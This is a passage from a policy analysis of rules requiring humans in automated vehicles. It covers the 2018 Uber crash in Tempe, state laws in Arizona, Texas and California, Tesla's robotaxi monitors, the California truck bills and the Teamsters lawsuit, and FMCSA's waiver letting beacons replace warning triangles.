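| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
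| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors had detected her in time, but the software failed to predict where she would go. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. The software also made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

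Once the system recognized an emergency, its design left the response to the safety driver. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so the system suppressed hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It gave no alert when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake up to a set limit if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

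Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but tests by an independent British laboratory supported its findings. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's system on.

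That left one person as the main defense, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the center console, where the phone was. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

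The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time. It named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

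### Why a person in the seat was not enough

The safety driver seemed qualified. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the self-driving system on, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months before the crash. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. When Uber reviewed other drivers' videos, usually after someone reported a problem, it found 18 people breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The true number was probably higher, because Uber checked so few recordings.

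NTSB treated her behavior as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It reviewed research on monitoring in air traffic control, aviation and industry and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. This is a problem for any rule that relies on a human watcher, because as the software improves, the watcher becomes less likely to notice the remaining errors. NTSB (2023) repeated the point in a letter to federal trucking regulators, warning that a licensed driver in the seat did not by itself reduce the risk enough.

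The letter also mentioned a minor crash in Las Vegas involving a self-driving shuttle. The attendant aboard was paying attention but could not take over effectively because the shuttle had no ordinary controls. The Tempe driver had a steering wheel and pedals but was not watching, and so was also unable in practice to change the outcome.

Uber already had a trained, licensed person in the driver's seat, so a stricter presence rule would not have saved Herzberg. A second person in the car might have helped. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Uber told investigators that it made this operational decision so it could run more test cars. Halving the crew lets the same number of staff run twice as many cars at once.

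The NTSB concluded that removing the second person increased the demands on the driver and took away a safeguard. Arizona had no rule requiring a second person.

Uber's later changes give some idea of what real supervision costs. The company put two people back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. At the earlier illustrative wage of $25, two people cost $50 per vehicle-hour, not counting the breaks and cameras. A law that requires only a person in the seat lets a company comply for half that. Because attentive supervision costs more than mere presence, commercial pressure can weaken a human requirement even if no one repeals it.

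Companies can also use the Tempe findings to argue for removing the driver. They can say that if people are bad at watching automation, a rule requiring them to do it offers false comfort. This argument is good once the automated system is safe on its own. It did not apply to Uber's system in 2018, which would also have hit Herzberg with nobody aboard.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Shortly before the crash, Ducey's aides had told Phoenix New Times that if a fully autonomous test vehicle negligently killed someone, the company operating it could be criminally liable just like a person. But Uber's car had a safety driver, and her presence probably made it easier to place the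 criminal blame on her.

### What the death changed in Arizona

Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing. Korosec (2018), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*, called the move notable for a governor who favored light regulation to attract technology companies. Uber closed its Tempe operation that May. In October, Ducey created an institute to research automated vehicles and recommend policy.

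Arizona's testing rules did not change. When NTSB reported in November 2019, any other developer could still test there just as Uber had. The March 2018 order required a written statement only when nobody was in the car, so companies using safety drivers did not have to file anything. NTSB recommended that Arizona require every developer to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and have experts review it before testing began.

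In 2021, Arizona passed House Bill 2813, which put much of the governor's 2018 executive order on self-driving vehicles into statute, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The bill passed the House 59 to 0 and the Senate 26 to 1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*. Given those margins, companies probably did not need to push hard for it.

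According to an Arizona State Senate fact sheet from March 2021, the bill lets a fully autonomous vehicle run without a driver once the company has filed a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police. The automated system is legally the driver when it is on. A test car with a person aboard needs a licensed driver who is "able to resume control", but the fact sheet lists no requirement to check that the driver is paying attention.

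The statute also makes it harder to bring back a human-driver requirement. No other traffic law may require a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle that meets the statute's conditions. Counties and cities may not impose taxes, fees or other requirements on the vehicles, so a city could not respond to a crash like Tempe's by requiring safety drivers on its streets. Only two state agencies may make rules, and those rules may not be "unreasonable or unduly burdensome".

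Even the suspension of Uber might be harder to repeat. Under the bill, the transportation department can restrict these vehicles for safety reasons only through the bill's own procedure. The department must have evidence that a vehicle is not in "safe mechanical condition", then give notice and allow time for a correction. The probable cause of the Tempe crash was an inattentive operator, and the car had no mechanical defects. Officials could perhaps interpret the phrase to include badly designed software, but it would be harder to apply to careless supervision.

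At least one bill would have reversed course. Senate Bill 1466, which Senator Bravo introduced in 2025, would have required any autonomous vehicle carrying goods to have a licensed human aboard who could watch it at all times and intervene. It would also have ended Waymo's service in the state by barring autonomous vehicles from carrying paying passengers. Arizona still required no licensed driver in Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles in July 2026, according to IIHS.

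Pennsylvania reacted differently to the same death. Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh, and state officials told NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their testing guidance of July 2018. The guidance asked companies testing above 25 miles an hour to put a second person in the front or give a lone driver extra training. The permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state obtained one and used two people. So companies would accept an expensive human safeguard during testing, when they had no fares to lose and wanted the state's approval. The safeguard did not become a lasting rule for commercial service, and by July 2026 IIHS listed Pennsylvania among the states that allow deployment without a licensed driver.

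The Tempe crash affected for a while how carefully some companies and states tested self-driving cars, but neither state ended up with a driver requirement for commercial cars. The crash was mixed evidence for such a requirement, because it showed that Uber's system needed competent supervision but also that an ordinary safety driver might not provide it. A legislature acting on that evidence could have required attention monitoring or allowed driverless operation only after a safety review. Arizona's legislature did neither, and a wish to keep companies in the state explains this better than the safety evidence does.

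### Texas and Tesla's monitors

Texas had no existing rule requiring a human in the vehicle. Senate Bill 2205, in force from September 2017, allowed automated vehicles to operate with or without a human inside. Each vehicle had to be capable of obeying traffic law, carry a recording device, meet federal standards, and be registered and insured. The law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offenses. It also barred cities from regulating the vehicles.

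Florida's 2019 act and Arizona's 2021 statute contain similar bans. The two are worded almost identically, which suggests that legislators worked from a common model. Such a ban spares companies from negotiating with dozens of city councils, but it also takes the decision away from the local governments that deal with stalled cars and blocked fire engines. Austin can't set its own rules, but it publishes a dashboard of incidents involving the vehicles. Houston told ABC13 Houston that it had no equivalent (*New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

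The low entry requirements extended to insurance. According to the July 2026 IIHS table, Texas and Arizona require only the same liability coverage for driverless cars as for ordinary cars. Florida requires at least $1 million for cars in a ride-hailing network, and California requires at least $5 million. Companies choosing a state were comparing all of its rules, so it is difficult to tell how much the absence of a human-driver requirement mattered.

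Texas eventually added some control. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 2807 in June 2025, and its authorization requirement took effect in late May 2026. Companies now need permission from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles and an onboard camera, as ABC13 Houston reported, and the department can restrict, suspend or revoke the permission. Residents can file complaints with the state. In the spring before the change, one Waymo car tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way and another drove into floodwater in San Antonio.

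The law still did not require a driver in the car. That fits the cost hypothesis, since one authorization can cover a whole fleet. The safety case for driverless cars has also strengthened since 2017. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas argued in February 2026 that the data "increasingly shows" that advanced autonomous vehicles reduce crashes. But Texas had made its choice more than eight years earlier, when hardly any driverless cars were operating to provide data.

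On June 22, 2025, two days after Abbott signed the bill, Tesla started a small paid robotaxi service in Austin. Texas did not require anyone aboard, but Tesla put an employee in the front passenger seat of every car. This monitor could order the car to stop but could not easily reach the steering wheel or pedals, and so had less control than a safety driver. That September, Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat for trips that used highways.

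A company can evidently want a human in the car for its own reasons. Tesla started with so few cars that the monitors' wages were trivial, while a serious crash in the first weeks could have cost it far more. But the wage bill grows with the fleet. In January 2026 Tesla began carrying some passengers in Austin without a monitor, though most of its cars there still had one. Texas would not require authorization for another four months, so Tesla did not have to show any agency that the cars were ready. Uber's decision to remove its second crew member in 2017 was also internal, and no regulator reviewed it.

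The crash record doesn't show whether Tesla's decision was sound. By early 2026 the company had reported more than a dozen crashes in Austin to NHTSA, mostly from the months when every passenger trip had a monitor. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions as confidential, so outsiders could not tell which crashes a person in the car might have prevented, or how many others the monitors did prevent. In June 2026 ABC13 Houston found that Austin's dashboard listed only one collision so far that year across all companies. That count depends on which crashes city officials hear about, and it does not show how many miles the cars drove with nobody aboard.

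## California heavy trucks: vetoed bills and a lifted ban

The drivers whose wages companies would save by automating barely figured in the robotaxi cases, but they took part in the dispute over heavy trucks. California's truck drivers have a well-organized union, the Teamsters, which worked with allies to get a human-in-the-loop requirement for heavy trucks through the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times. In April 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) opened the state's roads to automated trucks under its own rules, which require a safety driver only for the first stage of testing.

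California's rules for heavy trucks were at first stricter than a requirement to have a human aboard. Its 2018 regulations, which let cars drive with nobody inside, banned automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, even with a driver. The ban was originally imposed because heavier vehicles do more damage in a collision, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025). Unions' objections about lost jobs also helped keep it in place, according to DiFeliciantonio's *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (2026). In January 2023, after years of lobbying, the DMV held a workshop on whether to start lifting the ban.

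### Two bills and two vetoes

That same month Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, introduced Assembly Bill 316, which would have prohibited heavy automated vehicles from testing, or from carrying goods or passengers, "without a human safety operator physically present". The DMV's ban was only a regulation, which the department could lift on its own. The bill would have kept a safety driver in the cab even if the DMV lifted the ban.

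The requirement would have lasted at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters sponsored the bill and highway safety advocates backed it. Technology companies, their lobbyists and chambers of commerce opposed it, and so did one of Newsom's own top business officials, as StateScoop reported. The Senate passed it 36 to 2, according to CDLLife's *Bill to outlaw self-driving semis without a human in the cab vetoed*. That was well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but after Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22, 2023, the legislature did not override him.

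Newsom called the bill unnecessary because a 2012 law already let the DMV decide how to regulate automated vehicles. He wrote that the department consulted the highway patrol and federal regulators and could suspend or revoke permits to protect the public. He did not argue that trucks were safe without drivers. Ten days after the veto, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Aguiar-Curry hoped that such incidents would change Newsom's mind, and in 2024 she reintroduced the bill as AB 2286. Companies called it a ban on their technology. She replied that it allowed testing and deployment with a person aboard, and that its opponents were the ones who wanted "a ban on humans in trucks" (Land Line, *Rules on autonomous trucks a trending topic at statehouses*). The bill would also have required a state report on how the trucks affected safety and employment. The legislature passed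 it, but Newsom vetoed it on September 27.

Newsom (2024) gave more reasons in his second message, *AB 2286 Veto Message*. He pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He added that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, which the bill's backers had not accepted. He also described draft DMV rules, published four weeks earlier, as the nation's most comprehensive standards for these vehicles.

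The number of jurisdictions supports an argument about keeping up with other states, but it doesn't show how the trucks performed there. The draft rules were a better reason because they offered a different set of safeguards, and Newsom listed the main ones. One would have confined trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles an hour or higher, which would have kept them away from most pedestrians and cyclists. Within seven months, the formal proposal of April 2025 had replaced that restriction with one that kept trucks off roads with limits of 25 or lower, with exceptions. The 50-mile-an-hour restriction, which Newsom had offered as one of the alternatives to a safety driver, is not in the final rules.

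### A third bill, and a law about people elsewhere

Aguiar-Curry's third attempt, AB 33 in 2025, would have required a safety driver in any automated vehicle delivering goods to a home, or to a business for its own use or for retail sale. A driverless truck could still have run between two warehouses, though the Senate's analysts thought the word "use" might be read to cover storage. The bill had no minimum weight, so it would also have applied to the small delivery vehicles that the DMV already allowed to run with nobody aboard. The penalty would have been $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one.

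This widened the opposition. Aurora and Kodiak, which develop automated trucks, opposed the bill alongside Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Nuro, as well as truck makers, grocers and the National Federation of the Blind of California. Most of its supporters were unions, joined by consumer groups, car dealers and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7, with 15 members not voting, and it cleared two Senate committees. On September 9, 2025, Senator Gonzalez, who had voted for the bill in committee, had it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025). It was still there in June 2026. With Newsom in office until January 2027, its supporters may have seen little point in sending him a bill that he could veto for a third time.

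California did enact a different kind of human requirement, Senate Bill 1246, on September 30, 2026. It does not require anyone in the vehicle. Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a license of the right class that is valid in California, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Companies will have to send a local technician immediately after a crash or when emergency officials ask for one. They will also need enough communications capacity for the largest possible number of simultaneous remote sessions. That requirement looks like a response to blackouts such as San Francisco's, although as summarized it covers communications capacity and not the number of people answering. City attorneys will be able to sue over some violations. The law takes effect in July 2028.

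| Bill | Vehicles covered | Person required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (2023) | 10,001 pounds or more | Safety driver on board | Vetoed |
| AB 2286 (2024) | 10,001 pounds or more | Safety driver on board | Vetoed |
| AB 33 (2025) | Any weight, when delivering goods to homes and businesses | Safety driver on board | Stalled in the Senate |
| SB 1246 (2026) | Automated vehicles generally | Local technicians, and US-based remote drivers where a company uses them | Law from July 2028 |

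The pattern fits the cost hypothesis fairly well. A technician, unlike a safety driver, can serve many vehicles, and the rule on remote drivers doesn't affect a company that never drives its vehicles remotely.

### What the DMV required instead

The rules of April 28, 2026 lifted the weight ban and set out three stages. A developer must first cover 500,000 miles in automated mode with a safety driver aboard. Up to 400,000 of those miles may be in other states if the company files the reports that California would have required, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. The developer must then cover another 500,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, again with at least 100,000 in California, before it can apply to deploy trucks commercially. Each distance is ten times what the DMV requires for self-driving cars.

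Driving half a million miles at 50 miles an hour takes 10,000 hours, or $250,000 in wages at the earlier illustrative rate of $25 an hour. Twenty trucks driving 10 hours a day would finish in 50 days. The wages are a small cost for a company that plans to run hundreds of trucks.

It also proves less than one might expect. If a system has serious crashes at an average rate of *λ* per mile, the chance that it has none in *n* miles is about

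*P* = e<sup>−*λn*</sup>

This falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. Over 500,000 miles, that corresponds to one serious crash every 167,000 miles. A first stage with no serious crashes would therefore be reasonable evidence only that the system crashes less often than that. At that rate, a long-haul driver who covers 100,000 miles a year would have a serious crash about every 20 months, which no trucking company would tolerate. The mileage provision sets no maximum crash rate.

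The DMV also reviews testing data and a safety case, and the safety case could make up for some of this. For driverless trucks, it must describe what triggers a request for remote help, how quickly staff respond and how long the signal takes to travel between the truck and the remote staff. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. But companies submit only a description of their evidence, because the DMV decided the full evidence could be too technical and voluminous to demand.

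These stages are weak evidence against the cost hypothesis. They keep a safety driver in place until developers meet a threshold fixed in advance, but that threshold is mainly a required driving distance, which any company with enough money can complete.

The rules also restrict driverless trucks to routes that are legal for their size and weight. The trucks may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stops. The California DMV kept this restriction to protect residential neighborhoods, school zones and city centers. According to its statement of reasons, it dropped a companion rule that would have made companies submit every route, after they objected that the list would be burdensome to maintain. Automated trucks may not carry hazardous materials that require a warning placard, bulk liquids in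 tankers, oversize loads or household moves, so for now the law protects the jobs of drivers who haul the most dangerous freight. With narrow exceptions, automated trucks may not carry passengers either.

According to the California Assembly, remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow the same working-hour rules as drivers in the cab, which allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift. They must also meet federal standards for commercial drivers and join a drug and alcohol testing program. The rules set no such limit on hours for remote drivers of cars or for remote assistants. The truck limit applies to each driver, so a truck can keep moving if another remote driver takes over when the first one's shift ends.

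Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August 2026, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). Both permits require a safety driver behind the wheel. Kodiak already had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Its chief executive, Don Burnette, called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation", according to Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026). For now, California requires a human driver in self-driving heavy trucks, but like the robotaxi requirement, this one covers testing and lapses before commercial service begins.

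### The Teamsters' lawsuit

On August 5, 2026, days before the DMV granted those permits, Teamsters California asked the Alameda County Superior Court to strike down the new rules. The union's main objection is procedural. California agencies must prepare a detailed economic assessment for a "major" regulation, and the union says the DMV avoided this by using a process meant for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year. The DMV had estimated the cost at $5.8 million. Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reports that the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year, or almost $576 million with indirect costs included. The union also accuses the department of failing to consider the risk to other motorists.

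The union's figures count what truck companies would spend in California on buildings, vehicles, technicians and test drivers. Its legal case therefore depends partly on the new rules bringing investment and some hiring, even though its political case is about the jobs that would disappear later. In its complaint, the union warns that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed California drivers. Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) noted that a similar number of self-employed drivers could also be affected.

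According to the complaint, the DMV maintained that its rules were unlikely to eliminate any California jobs. That could well be true for the first year, when every truck would need a safety driver. It is hard to believe for later years, because companies build these trucks in large part to save on drivers. An assessment limited to first-year costs could miss most of the effect on jobs that the two sides are fighting about.

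The DMV, the Department of Finance and the governor's office declined to comment when the union sued, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. A union win would probably bring back the old ban until the missing assessment was completed. It would not put a human requirement into law, and the DMV could adopt the same rules again.

Delay might still help the union a lot, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. According to Teamsters California, Xavier Becerra, whom Engadget described in August as Newsom's likely successor, committed to reversing the heavy-truck rules if elected. He took that position only after pressure from organized labor. Because the DMV wrote these rules as a regulation, a new governor's administration could rewrite them without the vote of the legislature that changing a statute would require.

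### Truck bills in other states

Colorado repeated California's experience in 2025. Its legislature passed a bill requiring a driver in any commercial vehicle operated by an automated driving system, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. Polis argued that the requirement "may undermine innovation of future technologies that could increase road safety", as quoted by Fitzgerald in *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules*. Polis and Newsom are both Democrats who vetoed bills passed by Democratic legislatures. The requirement may have done better with legislators because governors answer for a whole state's economy and see themselves as competing with other governors for companies.

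In 2024, bills to require a person in automated trucks failed in the legislatures of Florida, Indiana and Iowa. South Dakota authorized trucks with nobody behind the wheel, over the objections of its police officers' association, and barred its cities from regulating them.

In 2024 the Kentucky House added a compromise to House Bill 7, which legalized driverless vehicles. Automated trucks over 62,000 pounds would need a human driver for two years after enactment. The threshold would cover a fully loaded long-haul truck, which can weigh 80,000 pounds, but not most delivery trucks. The House passed the amended bill 61 to 31 and sent it to the Senate, which could still revise it. If the requirement became law unchanged, it expired in 2026.

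California's AB 33 would have kept the safety driver requirement until lawmakers voted to end it. The DMV would have had to report after about five years on whether to keep, change or remove the driver, and the legislature would have had to hold a hearing. Under Kentucky's clause, supporters of a safety driver would have to win a new vote to keep one. This difference is large in practice because it's usually easier to block a bill than to pass one. A two-year requirement also hardly delays companies that need two years to get ready anyway.

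### The safety argument and the jobs argument

Supporters of requiring a safety driver first cite the weight of trucks. Peter Finn of Teamsters California said that the dangers of robotaxis "scale up exponentially" with trucks up to 16 times heavier and moving at highway speeds. Strictly speaking, the energy in a crash rises in proportion to weight and to the square of speed, not exponentially. A truck 16 times as heavy as a robotaxi and traveling at 65 miles an hour instead of 25 carries about 108 times the energy. This difference is a good reason to demand more evidence before letting trucks drive themselves.

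It is a weaker reason to expect a person in the cab to prevent the crash, as the Tempe case showed. AB 33 defined its safety operator by training and license, and the Senate's summary of the bill mentions no duty to check that the operator was watching the road.

The industry argues that human drivers are the danger. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association said that AB 316 would lock in an unacceptable level of safety, as reported in NewsNation's *FAQ*. This would be persuasive if driverless trucks had been shown to crash less than human-driven ones, but in 2023 nobody had driven them enough miles to show that. Even if human drivers are dangerous, it doesn't follow that adding a safety driver makes an automated truck less safe. The bills would have allowed automated trucks on the road with a person on board, and their main effect would have been to remove the saving on wages. A better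 version of the industry's argument is that without that saving, companies would build fewer automated trucks, and any safety benefit would arrive later.

Public opinion partly supports both sides. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter vehicle rules, 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks. But 61% said that minimum government safety requirements for the companies would address their concerns about driverless vehicles, so many people may care more about proof of safety than about having a driver.

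Estimates of job losses vary widely. The head of the California Labor Federation estimated in 2023 that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). Aguiar-Curry later spoke of up to 3 million transportation jobs at risk. Figures this large are closer to counts of the people who now do the work than to forecasts of how many would lose it, or when. Chenoweth's *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) noted that companies respond by pointing to a shortage of drivers. A shortage would soften the losses at first, but it would not protect drivers once the trucks became cheap and common.

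Neither side would settle because so much money was at stake. At $25 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 200,000 drivers earn about $10 billion a year. A safety driver requirement preserves nearly all of that income, while driverless operation lets companies and their customers keep much of it.

With a rule about who sits in the cab, California more or less has to choose between protecting workers and leading in technology, at least once the trucks are safe, though Newsom wrote that it need not. A requirement based on safety can be dropped when the trucks no longer need the person, but one based on jobs has no such end point, because better software increases the threat to drivers. Supporters of these bills argued for both safety and jobs, and AB 33's official review would have covered both. A company could have shown that its trucks were safer than human drivers and still have had to keep paying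 someone to sit in each one.

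## Warning triangles and brake pedals: exemptions from federal rules

Some federal rules require a human in the vehicle without mentioning automation. Their drafters wanted, for example, a visible warning behind a stopped truck or brakes that respond to a foot, and assumed a driver would be there. No legislature debated these rules as human-in-the-loop requirements, but they can keep driverless vehicles off the road about as effectively as California's vetoed truck bills would have. Companies have mainly responded by seeking exemptions.

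### The triangle rule

A truck driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic has ten minutes to set out warning devices at prescribed places in front of and behind the truck. Most drivers use three reflective triangles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, also requires a truck's outside lamps to stay lit without flashing, so a flashing light on the cab can't replace the warning devices.

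Software cannot get out of a stopped truck and place a warning triangle 100 feet down the road. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called the rule a de facto ban on automated trucking. That is slightly too strong, because a company could station technicians along its route, if FMCSA accepted a technician where the rule names the driver. If the route is 240 miles long and technicians drive a mile a minute, the company would need one every 20 miles, or twelve in all, to reach any stopped truck within ten minutes. At the earlier illustrative wage of $25, they would cost $300 an hour, however many trucks were running. That is $30 per truck-hour with ten trucks on the route, which is more than a driver in each cab would cost, but $3 with 100 trucks. The rule was therefore most expensive per truck for companies that were just starting.

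In March 2023, FMCSA published a petition from Waymo and Aurora for a five-year exemption that would let automated trucks flash amber beacons mounted high on the cab instead of putting out warning triangles (FMCSA 2023). The request also covered "similarly situated companies" and "any configuration of similar effectiveness", so it came close to asking for a new rule for the whole industry.

The agency received 51 comments, of which 25 were in favor, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. Truck makers, freight companies and a national police organization supported the petition. Transport unions, safety campaigners, a lighting suppliers' group and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) objected. Many people on both sides had money or jobs at stake, but the objections that FMCSA took up were mostly about evidence.

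### Beacons against triangles

The companies submitted two studies, which FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) examined. For the first, which Waymo sponsored, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a closed track, half by day and half at night. The researchers concluded that participants preferred the beacons. But when asked which device was better for signaling a stopped truck, 8 out of 10 who answered chose triangles.

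The most worrying result came from a truck parked on the shoulder after a curve, in daylight. All 12 drivers who met it with triangles noticed it, against 9 of the 12 who met it with beacons. FMCSA described this as significantly worse, but the numbers are too small to show that. If the devices worked equally well and three of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck anyway, the chance that all three would be in the beacon group is

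C(12,3) / C(24,3) = 220 / 2,024 ≈ 11%

Chance would produce a result like this one time in nine, which is a reason to run a larger test. The companies had to show that beacons are as good as triangles, and this result is no evidence of that.

Aurora ran the other study itself, stopping a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and using sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Overall, drivers responded slightly more often to the beacons than to the triangles, but they responded slightly less often to the beacons in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes in total. FMCSA also noted that one of the curves appeared to have a speed limit of 75 miles an hour, so it can't have been sharp.

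Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so drivers may have been reacting to the truck itself rather than to either device. A light on the cab is also farther from approaching drivers than a triangle behind the truck. If the truck is 70 feet long and the triangle is 100 feet behind it, the difference is about 170 feet, which a driver covers in 1.8 seconds at 65 miles an hour. In both studies a person apparently switched on the beacons, so neither tested whether an automated system would do so in time.

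### A refusal, a lawsuit and a waiver

FMCSA refused the petition on December 27, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. It could legally grant the exemption only if it found that the exemption would likely be at least as safe as the existing rule. It thought the evidence was far too weak to justify exempting an unlimited number of companies using loosely defined equipment. It also rejected the argument that beacons would save drivers from a dangerous walk into traffic, because the trucks in the petition would have no driver aboard except in tests. The agency left open the possibility of a narrower request from specified companies.

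Aurora sued the Department of Transportation in January 2025, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* reported that in October, under the Trump administration, FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver to use the beacons, and Aurora said it would drop the suit.

FMCSA (2026) explained its change of mind in a letter to Aurora when it issued another waiver in April 2026. Set beside the refusal, the waiver's terms answer most of the earlier objections:

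| Objection in December 2024 | Answer in the waiver |
|---|---|
| Vaguely described beacons | Fixed rules for height, color, brightness and flashing |
| Unnamed companies | Each company notifies FMCSA and certifies that it meets the terms |
| Poor visibility at curves and hills | Trucks run mainly on interstate highways |
| Possible power failure | Backup power for the beacons |
| No monitoring | Crash reports within five days, and a data report after each term |
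| Little test data, and no test without a device | No new experiment |

These are improvements, though the waiver was broader than it looked. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) allowed any company with Level 4 trucks to join by sending a certification and to start after one business day, even if the agency had not replied. Kodiak joined this way.

The last row of the table matters most. In 2024, FMCSA counted the lack of a comparison with an unmarked truck against the companies. In 2026, it wrote that, "without information on the level of safety the current regulatory requirements provide", the same two studies were reasonable support for the waiver. Nobody had shown how well triangles work, so the agency accepted evidence that drivers respond to beacons about as often as to triangles.

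FMCSA acknowledged in *Warning Devices for Stopped CMVs*, a page on its research plans, that it had never run an experiment on warning devices and that other people's research was inconsistent. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) described a planned closed-course test with 256 drivers, partly to provide a baseline for exemption decisions. That notice appeared in December 2025, more than two months after the first waiver took effect.

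The lack of evidence about warning triangles could support either decision, so the result depended on who had to supply that evidence. Between 2024 and 2026 that burden moved from the companies to the people defending the rule, although the legal test stayed the same. Safety evidence therefore explains little of the reversal. Tighter terms explain some of it, and the change of administration probably explains much of the rest. FMCSA listed "to enable commercial deployment" among its reasons.

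### From three months to five years

By law, FMCSA may grant waivers only for "unique events" and for no more than three months. It reasoned that running a truck without a driver who could place warning devices was unique because nobody had done it before. But FMCSA promised in the first waiver that the waiver "will be reissued" unless something went wrong. The waiver it issued in July 2026 ran until October 9, a year after the first began.

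By then, a longer exemption had replaced the waiver. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reported that it runs from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031. Other companies with equivalent trucks can again join by notifying the agency and showing that they meet the conditions. The beacons must come on within five minutes, half the time the waiver allowed. Exempted trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and companies must report certain crashes within five days and file annual reports. The law allows renewal for further five-year periods.

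*FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that automated trucking companies welcomed the decision. OOIDA had argued that the tests did not cover a wide enough range of weather, light, traffic and roads, and other groups worried that a trailer could block the lights. FMCSA concluded that Aurora's studies and data, combined with the exemption's conditions, were enough. It also noted that drivers would not have to walk into traffic, the benefit it had dismissed in 2024. This argument was now slightly stronger because Aurora's new request also covered automated trucks with a person aboard.

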